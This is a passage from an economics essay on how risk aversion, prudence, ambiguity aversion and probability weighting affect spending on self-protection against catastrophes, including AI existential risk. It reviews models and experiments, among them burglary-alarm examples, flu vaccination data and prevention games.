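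Evidence on how the value of a statistical life changes with income suggests that γ is too high. In Lashkari (2023), *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the income elasticity of that value (the percentage it rises when income rises by 1%) equals γ plus the ratio of consumption to the value of a statistical life. Published estimates of the elasticity run from about 0.5 to 1. Using a ratio of 1/6, Lashkari infers a γ between 0.3 and 0.8. Martin and Pindyck report that work in finance and macroeconomics puts γ between 2 and 5, or higher.

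If γ is 0.8, any life in the model is better than death, and halving the risk of extinction is worth about three times as much as halving the risk of a 90% loss. A single value of γ cannot easily describe how investors behave, how people's spending on safety rises with income, and how bad near-total ruin would be. Anyone who uses a power function for all three should say which of them it is meant to fit.

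### Extinction after years of going without

People who pay now to prevent extinction later do lose something if it happens anyway, because they will have consumed less in the meantime. As Lashkari describes Charles Jones's models of AI risk, the 2024 model gives the catastrophe a utility of zero, while in the 2025 model people have already given up some consumption when it happens.

Whether this brings back the probability threshold depends on how people feel about risks to their lifetime utility. In the usual model, they add up utility over time and average the total across possible outcomes, so they are neutral towards such risks. They are indifferent between half of the possible future utility for certain and a coin toss between all of it and none. Huber's approach allows for aversion to these risks by applying a concave function to lifetime utility before averaging.

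Take the exponential form, −exp(−εU), where U is lifetime utility and ε is the aversion to risk in it. Let S be the utility of the future that extinction would destroy, and let K = ε·S. If extinction comes, marginal utility on the new scale is exp(K) times what it would be if people survived. The condition for the best level of spending becomes

−p′(e)·[exp(K) − 1] = ε·u′(w₁ − e)·{1 + p(e)·[exp(K) − 1]}.

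A person who is neutral towards lifetime risk spends until −p′(e)·S = u′(w₁ − e). Aversion to that risk therefore multiplies the value at stake by

[exp(K) − 1] / (K·{1 + p·[exp(K) − 1]}).

The second column of the table illustrates K by showing the share of S that a person would accept for certain in place of the coin toss. The third column applies when only survivors bear the cost, and the others apply when everyone bears it beforehand.

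| K | Sure share accepted | Only survivors pay | Paid beforehand, p = 0.1% | Paid beforehand, p = 1% | Paid beforehand, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 21% | 6.4 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 12% | 67 | 48 | 13 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 7% | 2,200 | 96 | 10 | 1.0 |

As K grows, the multiplier rises without limit if only survivors pay, but rises and then falls if people pay beforehand. In the second case, when p is 1%, the multiplier peaks at a little over 13, with K near 6, and falls below 1 only when K is about 100. The multiplier equals 1 when p equals 1/K − 1/(exp(K) − 1), which is the earlier formula for a risk-neutral person and one with exponential utility, with K in place of a × L.

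So the threshold returns, but for a risk of extinction of 1% or less it lies far above the probability unless K is enormous. Moderate aversion to lifetime risk raises spending several times over. Beyond that, the size of the increase depends heavily on p and K, and K is very hard to measure. Choices about money don't reveal it, because people with the same views about spreading consumption over time can still differ in ε.

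### How much depends on discounting

Antoine Bommier and Bertrand Villeneuve argued in 2012 that the standard literature on the value of life assumes people are neutral towards risk in how long they live. When they allowed for risk aversion, they found that current practice gives too little weight to saving the young, who lose the most by dying early.

In *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014) apply the idea to society as a whole. In their model, greenhouse gases build up and raise the chance of a collapse, after which welfare no longer depends on what people did earlier. They compare the standard planner, who discounts future utility by 1.5% a year and is neutral towards lifetime risk, with one who doesn't discount for time alone but has the exponential aversion described above. They set ε so that both planners would choose the same long-run interest rate if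 pollution did not affect the risk of collapse.

The two planners behave almost identically unless their actions affect the danger. In that case, under the lower of two risk profiles, the standard planner lets carbon accumulate much as before, while the risk-averse planner keeps it below 1,200 billion tonnes, about twice the pre-industrial level. Replacing the standard planner with the risk-averse one changes policy about as much as making the pollution-related risk a hundred times greater.

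This comparison does not show that risk aversion alone accounts for a factor of a hundred. Bommier and colleagues call the overall effect of raising ε ambiguous, citing Dionne and Eeckhoudt. A higher ε gives the planner more reason to avoid collapse, but it also makes consumption today more valuable, because people would at least have enjoyed that much if the collapse came soon. At constant consumption and a constant annual risk of collapse μ, these two effects cancel exactly in Bommier and colleagues' formulas, so the value of reducing the risk is u/(u′·μ) for the risk-averse planner, whatever ε is.

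For the standard planner with a discount rate θ, the value is u/(u′·(μ + θ)). If μ is 0.01% a year and θ is 1.5%, the risk-averse planner's value is 151 times as high. The whole difference comes from θ, since the formulas are identical when θ is zero. In Bommier and colleagues' simulations, the gap nearly closes when θ falls to 0.1%. Aversion to lifetime risk instead offers another explanation for market interest rates, as it lets a planner match them without caring less about people merely because they are born later.

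Aversion to lifetime risk is also ethically contested. For a society, it means preferring a known number of deaths to a gamble with the same average number but a chance that everyone dies. Ralph Keeney and Peter Fishburn defended this preference in the 1980s. Marc Fleurbaey has argued for the opposite preference, because if a few people are certain to die, they end up much worse off than the survivors. Bommier and colleagues add that a planner who dislikes such gambles may choose policies that lower every individual's expected welfare to reduce the risk to society as a whole.

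Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. The value of a statistical life measures what living people would pay to reduce risks to themselves, so it leaves out what they or a planner would pay for later generations to exist. He also lists existential catastrophes that would kill nobody, such as mass unemployment from automation or an extreme concentration of economic and political power. People would still be alive afterwards and might badly need the money they had spent on prevention.

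## Unknown probabilities and safeguards that may fail

The models so far assume that people know how likely a loss is and how much each dollar spent on protection lowers it. A homeowner can get rough figures for both from crime statistics. For a disaster that has never happened, experts may give estimates that differ tenfold, and nobody can be sure that the safeguards will work. As before, figures without a named source are new calculations.

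### Two possible probabilities

Suppose one lottery pays a prize with probability one half. A second pays the same prize with a probability of either one quarter or three quarters, each equally likely. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, use this pair to illustrate ambiguity aversion, which is a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, beyond any dislike of risk. The average chance of winning is one half in both lotteries, so someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent between them, while an ambiguity-averse person prefers the first.

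Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji turned this dislike into a formula in 2005, now known as the smooth model. Suppose the loss probability is either p₁(e) or p₂(e), and a person gives these candidates weights of q and 1 − q. She works out her expected utility under each one:

Uᵢ = pᵢ(e)·u(w − e − L) + (1 − pᵢ(e))·u(w − e).

She then maximises

q·φ(U₁) + (1 − q)·φ(U₂),

where φ is now an increasing function that describes her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, she is ambiguity-neutral and simply uses the average probability. If φ is concave, she dislikes it when her expected utility depends heavily on which candidate is true.

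The homeowner with $100,000 and logarithmic utility could lose $40,000 to a burglar. The chance of a burglary is either 10% or 30%, and she thinks these are equally likely. Her position is worth a sure $95,020 to her if the chance is 10%, and a sure $85,790 if it is 30%. If φ(U) = −exp(−9U), she weighs these two sure amounts as someone with a curvature γ of 10 would weigh money, and values her position at $89,270. An ambiguity-neutral homeowner would value it at $90,290.

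The table shows the most each would pay for four kinds of protection. All three alarms lower the average chance of burglary from 20% to 15%.

| Protection | Chance of burglary afterwards | Ambiguity-neutral | Ambiguity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm that takes five points off either chance | 5% or 25% | $2,290 | $2,230 |
| Alarm that prevents a quarter of burglaries | 7.5% or 22.5% | $2,290 | $2,680 |
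| Alarm that works only if the chance was 10% | 0% or 30% | $2,290 | $1,060 |
| Safe that cuts the loss to $30,000 | 10% or 30% | $2,800 | $3,260 |

As Alary and colleagues explain, an ambiguity-averse person behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with more pessimistic beliefs. Without protection, this homeowner acts as if the chance of burglary were about 24%. Her pessimism makes her value the safe more, because she thinks she is more likely to need it. But the alarm lowers the chance of burglary by five percentage points however pessimistic she is, and she thinks it more likely that she will have to pay for it out of the $60,000 that a burglar leaves her.

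### Why ambiguity aversion can raise or lower self-protection

Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, found that ambiguity aversion raises spending on both. Alary and colleagues agree about self-insurance but find that ambiguity aversion tends to lower self-protection. The results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about how spending changes the candidate probabilities. Snow assumes that it cuts every candidate by the same percentage, as the second alarm does. Alary and colleagues drop this assumption and show that ambiguity aversion lowers self-protection if spending cuts every candidate by the same number of percentage points, as the first alarm does.

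One condition covers both cases when there are two candidates. Let D(e) be the gap between the higher and the lower probability, and let e* be the best level of spending for an ambiguity-neutral person. At e*, her net gain from another dollar is zero on average across the two candidates, so if it is positive under one, it must be negative under the other. An ambiguity-averse person with the same u gives extra weight to the higher probability, under which she is worse off. She therefore spends more if the dollar does more good under the higher probability than under the lower one, which requires

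−D′(e*)·[u(G) − u(B)] > D(e*)·[u′(B) − u′(G)].

As before, G is wealth without the loss and B is wealth after it. The left side is the extra benefit of the dollar under the higher probability, which exists only if spending narrows the gap. The right side is the extra utility she gives up by spending it, because she is then more likely to end up poor, when a dollar is worth more to her. Neither φ nor q appears, so the strength of her ambiguity aversion affects how much her spending changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

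In Snow's case, D shrinks by the same percentage as the average probability p. Since e* is best for the ambiguity-neutral person,

−p′(e*)·[u(G) − u(B)] = p·u′(B) + (1 − p)·u′(G).

The right side exceeds p·[u′(B) − u′(G)] by u′(G), so multiplying both sides by D/p shows that the condition always holds. In the case Alary and colleagues study, D′ is zero and the condition fails for anyone risk-averse. It fails by a larger margin if spending widens the gap.

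Many measures lie between these cases. With exponential utility, each additional dollar spent must narrow the gap by a fraction larger than a, the person's absolute risk aversion. If a homeowner has logarithmic utility and would have either $98,000 or $58,000, spending another $1,000 must narrow the gap by about 1.3%. The requirement is much harder to meet when the loss would leave her with very little. If γ is 2 and she would be left with $1,000, each additional dollar must narrow the gap by about 0.1%.

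Alary and colleagues also allow for several possible levels of wealth, only one of which has an ambiguous probability. Their result that self-protection falls then further requires that the person's absolute risk aversion decrease with wealth, and that the ambiguous outcome be bad enough that a dollar is worth more to her there than on average elsewhere. If that outcome is only mildly bad, the effect reverses, because a pessimist who expects it, and so expects to avoid something much worse, has less need to hold on to her money.

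Peter and Toquebeuf (2025), in *Mean-preserving capacities*, offer an alternative to the smooth model of ambiguity. They replace the list of candidate probabilities with an interval centred on the person's own estimate. The interval is wider when she perceives more ambiguity, and the weight she gives an event lies somewhere inside it. They apply this model to self-protection, among other decisions, and say it often needs fewer extra assumptions than other models. If an ambiguity-averse person always places the weight on a loss the same fraction of the way from the centre to the top of the interval, the condition above still applies, with the interval's width in place of D.

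The condition is much easier to meet for extinction. If only survivors bear the cost of protection, u′(B) again drops out and the right side becomes negative, so ambiguity aversion raises spending even when the gap stays the same. In 2010, Nicolas Treich reached the equivalent result for individual deaths. He showed that ambiguity aversion raises the value of a statistical life if money is worth more to people alive than dead, because ambiguity-averse people act as if their risk of death were higher. His numerical example suggested that the increase is modest.

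### Paying before the danger arrives

Timing changes the result for ambiguity aversion much as it does for prudence. Berger (2014) studies a person who pays today and faces the ambiguous loss tomorrow. She maximises today's utility plus the level of utility tomorrow that, if it were certain, would be as good to her as the ambiguous prospect. In symbols, with equal weight on both periods, this is

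u(w₁ − e) + φ⁻¹(q·φ(U₁) + (1 − q)·φ(U₂)).

The money is now spent in a period without ambiguity, so pessimism about the loss affects only the benefit and no longer makes each dollar more painful to give up. If φ is exponential, as in the homeowner's example, a uniform cut of five points is worth exactly as much to her as to an ambiguity-neutral person, and a proportional cut is worth more to her.

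With other forms of φ, spending also depends on how a person's absolute ambiguity aversion, −φ″/φ′, changes as her expected utility rises. If it falls, Berger calls her ambiguity-prudent, and she spends more than an ambiguity-neutral person whenever spending narrows the gap or leaves it unchanged. If it rises, she spends less than an ambiguity-neutral person whenever spending widens the gap or leaves it unchanged. In the remaining cases, the two effects conflict.

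Berger also considers people who know the probability of the loss but not how bad things will be if it happens. Those with constant or falling absolute ambiguity aversion spend more on self-protection, because avoiding the loss also avoids the ambiguity. If people are instead unsure how good life will be without the loss, those with constant or rising absolute ambiguity aversion spend less, because protection makes them more likely to face that ambiguity.

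Berger's model has no saving. If the person can save, combining the conditions for saving and self-protection as before brings back her marginal utility after a loss, and the cost takes the same form as in Alary and colleagues' model. At a given level of savings, ambiguity aversion then again favours spending only if the gap is narrower, although her savings will also respond to the ambiguity.

### Climate catastrophe and disagreement between experts

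In 2017 Loïc Berger, Johannes Emmerling and Massimo Tavoni applied this kind of analysis to catastrophic climate change. Cutting emissions is self-protection in their model, because it lowers the probability of a catastrophe. Different scientific models imply different probabilities, and society may dislike not knowing which model is right. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni summarise the disagreement between models in a simple measure and let it change with how much society cuts emissions.

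They calibrated a numerical model linking the economy and the climate, using probabilities that experts gave for climate catastrophes in a survey. They found that aversion to this uncertainty justifies deeper cuts in emissions. The most important factor was how disagreement among the experts changes as emissions fall, which mattered more than how strongly society dislikes that disagreement.

The two-candidate condition explains why. If experts agree that a collapse is very unlikely in a slightly warmer world but disagree widely about how likely it is in a much hotter one, cutting emissions moves the world towards conditions on which they agree. This gives people who dislike ambiguity an extra reason to cut. That extra reason would be much weaker if experts disagreed just as much at every temperature.

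The calibration relies on experts who can say how the probability of catastrophe would change with temperature. Asking them only for the probability under current policies would not show whether cutting emissions makes their estimates more similar.

### When a safeguard may fail

Safeguards add another uncertainty because they may fail. A safe, for example, can turn out to be easy to open. Briys, Schlesinger and Graf v.d. Schulenburg studied unreliable protection in the 1991 paper that supplied the earlier example with exponential utility. They found that when self-insurance may fail, more risk-averse people no longer always buy more of it.

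The homeowner's $2,000 safe shows why. Suppose a burglar can open it one time in ten.

| Choice | No burglary | Burglary, safe holds | Burglary, safe fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe | $100,000 (80%) | – | $60,000 (20%) |
| Reliable safe | $98,000 (80%) | $68,000 (20%) | – |
| Unreliable safe | $98,000 (80%) | $68,000 (18%) | $58,000 (2%) |

(In the row without a safe, the last column is a burglary.) Like an alarm, the unreliable safe adds an outcome worse than any she faced before, in which she pays for the safe and still suffers the full loss. A person who judges every plan by its worst result would buy the reliable safe and refuse the unreliable one.

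The effect is large in Briys and colleagues' example. The table shows the best level of spending, as a share of the potential loss, with and without a one-in-ten chance that the protection does nothing.

| a × L | Always works | Fails one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 4% |
| 4 | 22% | 14% |
| 10 | 33% | 10% |
| 20 | 35% | 5% |

With the chance of failure, spending peaks when a × L is about 5 and then falls.

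If an alarm works with probability r and otherwise leaves the risk unchanged, the homeowner can average the two burglary probabilities, weighted by r, and treat the result as the probability with the alarm. The chance of failure adds no new outcome, because a homeowner could already pay for the alarm and still be burgled. The exception is an alarm that would remove the risk entirely if it worked, since only its failure makes that outcome possible. In the earlier example of a 10% chance of losing 100, someone with exponential utility and an a × L of 20 would pay 88 to remove the risk, but only 23 if the measure had a 1% chance of doing nothing. For someone with an a × L of 1, the payment stays near 16 in both cases.

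As Huber notes, Ehrlich and Becker assumed that people know the benefits of protection precisely. In 2021, Lu Li and Richard Peter dropped this assumption and studied uncertainty about how effective an effort will be, which they call technology risk. In the one-period model, this uncertainty does not change how much people who maximise expected utility spend on self-protection, as long as the average reduction in probability stays the same at every level of spending. Expected utility is linear in the loss probability, so only the average matters.

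Uncertain effectiveness affects self-insurance because it makes wealth after the loss uncertain. A prudent person values extra money more when her wealth is uncertain, which encourages her to spend on the safeguard. But an extra dollar spent on it saves the most when it works well, which is when she needs the money least. This discourages her from spending. Whether she spends more depends on how strong her prudence is relative to her risk aversion.

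An ambiguity-averse person does care whether the effectiveness of self-protection is uncertain. Suppose the homeowner knows her chance of burglary is 20%, and an alarm will either cut it to 10% or leave it at 20%, with equal weight on each. An ambiguity-neutral homeowner would pay $2,290, the same as for a sure cut to 15%. With the φ used earlier, an ambiguity-averse one would pay only about $2,020, because the alarm introduces ambiguity she didn't face before.

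### When people misjudge changes in probability

Ambiguity-averse people act on distorted probabilities because they don't know the true ones. People may also distort probabilities that they do know. Theories of this kind replace the probability of a loss, p, with a decision weight h(p), which runs from 0 when the loss is impossible to 1 when it is certain. In rank-dependent utility, the person maximises

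h(p(e))·u(w − e − L) + (1 − h(p(e)))·u(w − e).

At the best level of spending,

−h′(p)·p′(e)·[u(G) − u(B)] = h(p)·u′(B) + (1 − h(p))·u′(G).

The benefit depends on the slope of h, which determines how large a cut in probability feels, and the cost depends on the level of h, which determines how likely the bad state feels. A person can therefore exaggerate the chance of a disaster and still spend less on preventing it. Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas studied both kinds of protection with rank-dependent utility in 1993. They found that the main results for self-insurance still hold, while the effect of risk aversion on self-protection remains ambiguous.

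The slope matters alone in the dual theory that Menahem Yaari proposed in 1987, in which utility is linear in money and all aversion to risk comes from h. The condition reduces to −h′(p)·p′(e)·L = 1, so a person spends more than a risk-neutral one if the slope of h is above 1 at the remaining probability. Eeckhoudt, Laeven and Schlesinger (2017), in *Risk Apportionment*, use the example

h(p) = (1 + β)·p − β·p²,

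with β between 0 and 1. If β is positive, this person is risk-averse, and the slope is above 1 exactly when p is below one half. The probability threshold that Dionne and Eeckhoudt found for quadratic utility thus reappears in a theory with no curvature in u. When β is 1, the person would pay $3,700 to cut the chance of losing $40,000 from 10% to 5%, but only $1,300 to cut it from 70% to 65%. A risk-neutral person would pay $2,000 for either.

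The dual theory has its own version of prudence, a positive third derivative of h. Eeckhoudt and colleagues show that people with this trait spend more on self-protection if they also face an independent risk to their wealth that they can't control. In 2001, Christophe Courbage used the theory to re-examine how market insurance interacts with self-insurance and self-protection. Since every dollar counts the same in the dual theory, a person offered insurance at a fixed price per dollar of cover buys either full cover or none, unless she is indifferent. Under expected utility, people often buy partial cover.

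Etner and Jeleva (2012), in *Underestimation of probability modifications*, define a person as fatalist if she responds less to changes in probability than an expected-utility maximiser with the same utility function u. They consider self-protection, which gives a lower chance of the bad outcome in return for less money in every state. The fatalist rejects this trade whenever the expected-utility maximiser does, and sometimes when the maximiser accepts it. In the dual theory, a person is fatalist exactly when the slope of h is never above 1. If u is concave, it is sufficient that the slope of h is never above 1 and h(p) is never below p.

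Under these definitions, fatalism is separate from risk aversion and prudence. In the dual theory, both risk-averse and risk-loving people can be fatalists. Etner and Jeleva conclude that fatalists invest less in prevention, and suggest this is one reason investment is low.

Suppose the homeowner has logarithmic utility and gives an extra 10% of the weight to her worst outcome and another 10% to her best, as in a model by Michèle Cohen that Etner and Jeleva discuss. For any probability strictly between 0 and 1, h(p) is then 0.1 + 0.8·p, so she treats a 10% chance of burglary as 18% and a 5% chance as 14%. She would pay about $1,850 for the cut from 10% to 5%, compared with $2,440 if she used the true probabilities, even though she treats burglary as more likely than it is. Removing the last of the risk would matter much more to her, because h drops from about 10% to zero when the loss becomes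 impossible.

Experiments often find weighting functions that are steep near 0 and 1 and flat in between. A person with such a function may behave like a fatalist about common losses and overreact to changes in the probability of rare ones.

### Whether spending also reduces the uncertainty

In the one-period model, ambiguity aversion favours self-protection if the spending reduces the danger and also reduces uncertainty about it fast enough. Applying this condition requires working out what each plausible estimate of the danger would be after the spending.

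Suppose some experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and others at 20%. Experts disagree even more about whether AI will cause human extinction. A measure that halves the risk whoever is right lowers the estimates to 0.5% and 10%, which narrows the gap from 19 points to 9.5. A measure that lowers both estimates by one point leaves the gap at 19. A measure that works only if the optimists are right lowers their estimate to zero but leaves the other at 20%, which widens the gap to 20 points. People who dislike ambiguity have a reason to spend less on this last measure than its average effect would justify.

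Research that only reveals the true probability does not pass this test. Before the results arrive, people face either a 1% or a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the study doesn't change those prospects if they can't act on what they learn. Research becomes valuable when people can choose a different safeguard in each case, for example by paying for the expensive one only if the chance turns out to be 20%.

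## What experiments and behaviour outside the laboratory show

Economists have published only a few tests of how risk aversion and prudence affect self-protection, most of them since 2017. They have to measure each participant's prudence, and most use a method that Louis Eeckhoudt and Harris Schlesinger proposed in 2006. For example, a coin toss gives the participant €90 or €60. She must also take an even chance of gaining or losing €20 after one of these two results, and she chooses which one in advance. Both options have the same average and variance, but taking the risk with the €60 could leave her with only €40. Prudent people take it with the €90.

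Experimenters repeat the question with different amounts and count the prudent answers. Under expected utility, a prudent person should give the prudent answer every time, so three prudent answers out of five may reflect confusion rather than moderate prudence. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, object that the count has no clear link to the strength of prudence in the theory. They add that answers to these two-stage gambles may partly reflect ambiguity aversion.

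### Prevention games

In a laboratory experiment by Krieger and Mayrhofer (2017), prudent participants chose significantly less prevention than the others, as the one-period model predicts. Risk aversion did not significantly predict participants' choices. This is consistent with the theory, in which risk aversion alone has no definite effect on self-protection, but a noisy measure of risk aversion could produce the same result.

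The effect of prudence should also depend on when the loss occurs. Prudence should reduce self-protection if people pay out of the wealth that the loss would hit, and increase it if they pay in advance and can't save. Masuda and Lee (2018), in *Higher order risk attitudes and prevention under different timings of loss*, tested this with 119 participants in Osaka and Seoul. Each answered ten questions about prudence and five about risk aversion, then chose how much of 1,100 units of experimental money to spend on avoiding a loss of 800 units, worth about $15. Spending e units reduced the probability of loss to 200/(200 + e). A risk-neutral person would spend 200 units, which leaves a probability of one half. At that probability, the predictions depend only on whether people are prudent.

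For 69 participants, the money they spent to make a loss less likely and any loss itself came out of the same 1,100 units, in a single session. The other 50 also spent from 1,100 units on the day, but any loss came a week later, out of a further 1,300 units. If they spent 200, they would have 900 units left on the day and an average of 900 a week later, as Menegatti's model requires. Prudent people should therefore spend less than 200 in the first group and more than 200 in the second.

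About 60% of the participants gave all ten prudent answers, and 97% gave at least five. Yet average spending was almost the same in both groups, at 180.5 units when the loss was immediate and 182.8 when it was delayed. Both averages are below 200, but the second differs significantly from 200 only at the 10% level. For each additional prudent answer, participants spent about 11 fewer units when the loss was immediate and 13 fewer when it was delayed. Risk aversion had no significant effect in either group once Masuda and Lee adjusted for age, sex and impatience.

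The prediction held for the immediate loss but failed for the delayed one. One possible reason is that participants could save. They couldn't move units between the two dates in the game, but they could spend the cash whenever they liked, and in Peter's model prudence lowers self-protection once people can save. Masuda and Lee mention this possibility but could not test it. Someone with logarithmic utility who considered only the money in the game would spend about 96 units on the immediate loss and 212 on the delayed one. Participants' average spending on the two losses differed by much less.

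### Insurance that may not pay

Full insurance from a company that may refuse to pay is a form of self-protection. The buyer pays the premium whatever happens, and the policy lowers the probability that she will bear the loss, but not to zero. Lambregts, van Bruggen and Bleichrodt (2021), in *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity*, offered such policies to 117 students in Rotterdam. Each student received €25 to cover any losses and made 92 choices, one of which counted for real. In one choice, she could pay €1.40 to cut a 10% chance of losing €17.50 to 2%. The price of this policy, like that of every other, equalled the fall in her expected loss. Nine choices measured her risk aversion and nine measured her prudence, and all 18 involved losses.

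More risk-averse students bought the policies more often, and more prudent students bought them less often. The effect of risk aversion was stronger when Lambregts and colleagues considered only losses with a probability of one half or less, which is consistent with a probability threshold. But the probability of the loss had a larger effect than either trait, and students bought more often when the loss was more likely. This is hard to reconcile with expected utility, under which a risk-averse person at these prices should buy protection against rare losses and may refuse it against very likely ones.

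Students bought insurance less often when its chance of failing to pay was unknown. Overall, demand was about the same whether or not they knew the chance of the loss itself. For losses with a probability of 40% or less, though, demand was higher when the chance was unknown, as Snow's model predicts for people who dislike ambiguity. The students' measured ambiguity aversion did not explain why they avoided policies with an unknown chance of failure. Most of them disliked ambiguity about unlikely losses and liked it about likely ones, so a single score described them poorly.

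*Contract nonperformance risk and uncertainty in insurance markets* reports a large experiment in which a risk of non-payment cut demand for insurance by 17.1 percentage points, and uncertainty about the size of this risk cut it by 14.5 points. Risk-averse and ambiguity-averse participants reacted most strongly. A dislike of paying the premium and still bearing the loss would explain the reaction of the risk-averse participants.

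### Do people notice changes in probability?

Bleichrodt's "prevention puzzle" is that people often neglect prevention that seems well worth its price. The standard model allows for this but doesn't predict it. In 2022, Aurélien Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed an explanation based on decision weights. In many experiments, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so a graph of the weights looks like a reversed S with a flat middle. Reducing an intermediate probability therefore changes its weight little, which leads people to underinvest in protection against losses of intermediate probability.

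Drazen Prelec proposed a common formula for such weights in 1998:

h(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α),

where a lower α, between 0 and 1, means a stronger distortion. The table applies it with α = 0.65 to the homeowner who could lose $40,000 to a burglar. To isolate the effect of the weights, it assumes that her utility is linear in money.

| Cut in the chance of loss | Undistorted probabilities | With Prelec's weights |
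|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | $400 | $840 |
| 5% to zero | $2,000 | $5,200 |
| 10% to 5% | $2,000 | $1,970 |
| 35% to 30% | $2,000 | $1,310 |
| 50% to 45% | $2,000 | $1,330 |

This decision-maker would underinvest against a loss with a probability of 35% or 50%, but would pay twice the risk-neutral amount to halve a 2% risk, provided she knows the probabilities and believes them.

Masuda and Lee offer probability weighting as one possible explanation of their results, though they acknowledge that their experiment was not designed to test it. They apply Prelec's formula to the chance of escaping the loss and prove that a person with linear utility would then spend less than 200 units in their game, whether the loss is immediate or delayed. With an α of about 0.9, a mild distortion, she would spend about 181 units, close to the average in both groups. She would also give the prudent answer to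 all ten questions, although her utility function has no curvature. Counting prudent answers therefore can't separate prudence, in the sense of a positive third derivative of utility, from distorted probabilities.

The Rotterdam experiment is evidence against it. When Lambregts and colleagues measured attitudes to risk, the reversed S was the most common pattern. Most students avoided risk when the loss was unlikely and sought it when the loss was likely. Under Prelec's formula with α = 0.65, a student should value the cut from 10% to 2% at about €1.59 and buy it for €1.40. If the loss had a 90% chance and the policy again failed one time in five, she should value it at about €9.70 and refuse to pay the fair price of €12.60. But students bought more insurance as losses became more likely, including those whose answers had shown the reversed S.

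Lambregts and colleagues also mention a field experiment in the Philippines in which Baillon and others tried to influence health behaviour and did not find the pattern these weights predict. They also cite a study by Johannes Jaspersen and others in which simple rules of thumb generally predicted insurance choices better than either expected utility or prospect theory, which includes probability weighting.

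### Flu vaccination in the Netherlands

Mayrhofer and Schmitz (2020), in *Prudence and Prevention*, compared how 2,038 Dutch adults over 40 answered questions about prudence with whether they reported having a flu vaccination in the past 12 months. In 2009 the respondents had answered five questions about prudence and made five choices between a sure sum of €20 to €40 and an even chance of €65 or €5. Some played for real money and others answered hypothetically.

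The table compares people who gave four or five prudent answers with those who gave none or one, after adjusting for age, sex, education, health and other characteristics.

| Group | People compared | Share vaccinated | Difference for the more prudent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone over 40 | 1,535 | 45% | −6.3 points |
| Aged 41–59 | 834 | 20% | +0.3 points |
| Aged 41–59, ill or in poor health | 153 | 50% | −22.6 points |
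| Aged 60 and over | 701 | 75% | −7.5 points |

The three negative differences are significant only at the 10% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −16 to +1 points for people aged 60 and over, and from about −46 to +1 for the younger people in poor health. The evidence is a little stronger for the number of vaccinations over six years. Among those aged 60 and over, each additional prudent answer was associated with 0.12 fewer vaccinations, compared with an average of 2.5, a difference significant at the 5% level. *Prudence and Prevention* (Mayrhofer and Schmitz, 2025), the version published five years later, reports the negative relationship for people who are over 60 or chronically ill, but not for younger, healthy people.

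It isn't clear that this relationship arises for the reason the theory gives, which is that prudent people hold back because they would miss the money if the loss happened anyway. Dutch doctors recommend the flu vaccine to people over 60 and to those with certain illnesses, and these groups get it free. Getting vaccinated may still take time or make them worry about side effects, but neither leaves them much poorer if they catch flu. The chance of catching flu in a given year is also well below one half, and in that range the theory allows a prudent, risk-averse person to spend either more or less than a risk-neutral one.

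Risk aversion did not raise vaccination in any of the groups. Mayrhofer and Schmitz also found that more risk-averse people were no more likely to have mammograms, smear tests, lung X-rays or other cancer tests, which they count as self-insurance. Yet the one-period model's clearest prediction about risk aversion is that more risk-averse people will self-insure more. Either the theory describes health decisions poorly, or choices over €65 reveal little about how people feel about risks to their health.

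### Prevention among German school pupils

Schneider and Sutter studied 658 pupils at four German schools, nearly all aged between 10 and 18. To avoid two-stage gambles, they asked each pupil to choose repeatedly between a sure sum and an even chance of two amounts. They used 18 such choices to estimate the shape of each pupil's utility function without assuming a formula for it. Over the whole session, a pupil could earn at most 120% of the weekly pocket money recommended for their age.

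The pupils then described their own behaviour. Questions about prevention included whether they packed food for long journeys and whether they worked for good grades to keep their career options open. Schneider and Sutter found that prudence and risk aversion were both related to prevention, but only prudence was related to health behaviour such as smoking, drinking and compulsive smartphone use. They also found that answers to the usual survey question about willingness to take risks reflect prudence as well as risk aversion. Studies that rely on that question may therefore attribute an effect of prudence to risk aversion.

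These are associations between pupils' choices in experiments and their reports of their own behaviour. Packing a sandwich is very different from making a large financial sacrifice, and working for good grades has benefits besides protection against a future loss.

### Small stakes and private losses

The laboratory stakes are too small for risk aversion over total wealth to matter. A student in Rotterdam with €10,000 and power utility with a curvature γ of 2 would pay only about a fifth of a cent more than a risk-neutral student for the policy that cost €1.40. If risk aversion and prudence noticeably affected the students' choices, the students must have judged the gambles largely in isolation from the rest of their money. Their choices may therefore be a poor guide to how they would weigh a loss of half their wealth.

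Experimenters also usually state the probabilities. Even when Lambregts and colleagues hid them, the students knew that someone had filled a bag with ten tokens. People deciding how to prevent an unprecedented disaster know much less.

The losses in these experiments fell on the person who made the choice. In an earlier draft, Masuda and Lee (2017) described four versions of their game, which differed in the timing of the loss and in whether one person's choice affected others. The 2018 paper reports only the two timings. Flu vaccination comes closest to protection against a serious shared danger, because it also protects other people and flu can kill the elderly, but each person decides alone whether to have the vaccine. None of these studies had a group decide together how much to spend on preventing a loss that would strike all of them at once, and nobody in the experiments stood to lose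 most of what they had.

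## Which AI safety measures lower probability and which lower severity

Participants in the experiments knew whether their payment would lower the chance of a loss or its size. With AI safety measures, we have to work out which of the two they lower, and the answer depends on what counts as the loss.

### Where the loss is drawn

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give an example with invented numbers. In it, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's potential. The overall risk is therefore 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the chance of an outbreak, while a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens would halve the chance that an outbreak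 becomes an existential catastrophe.

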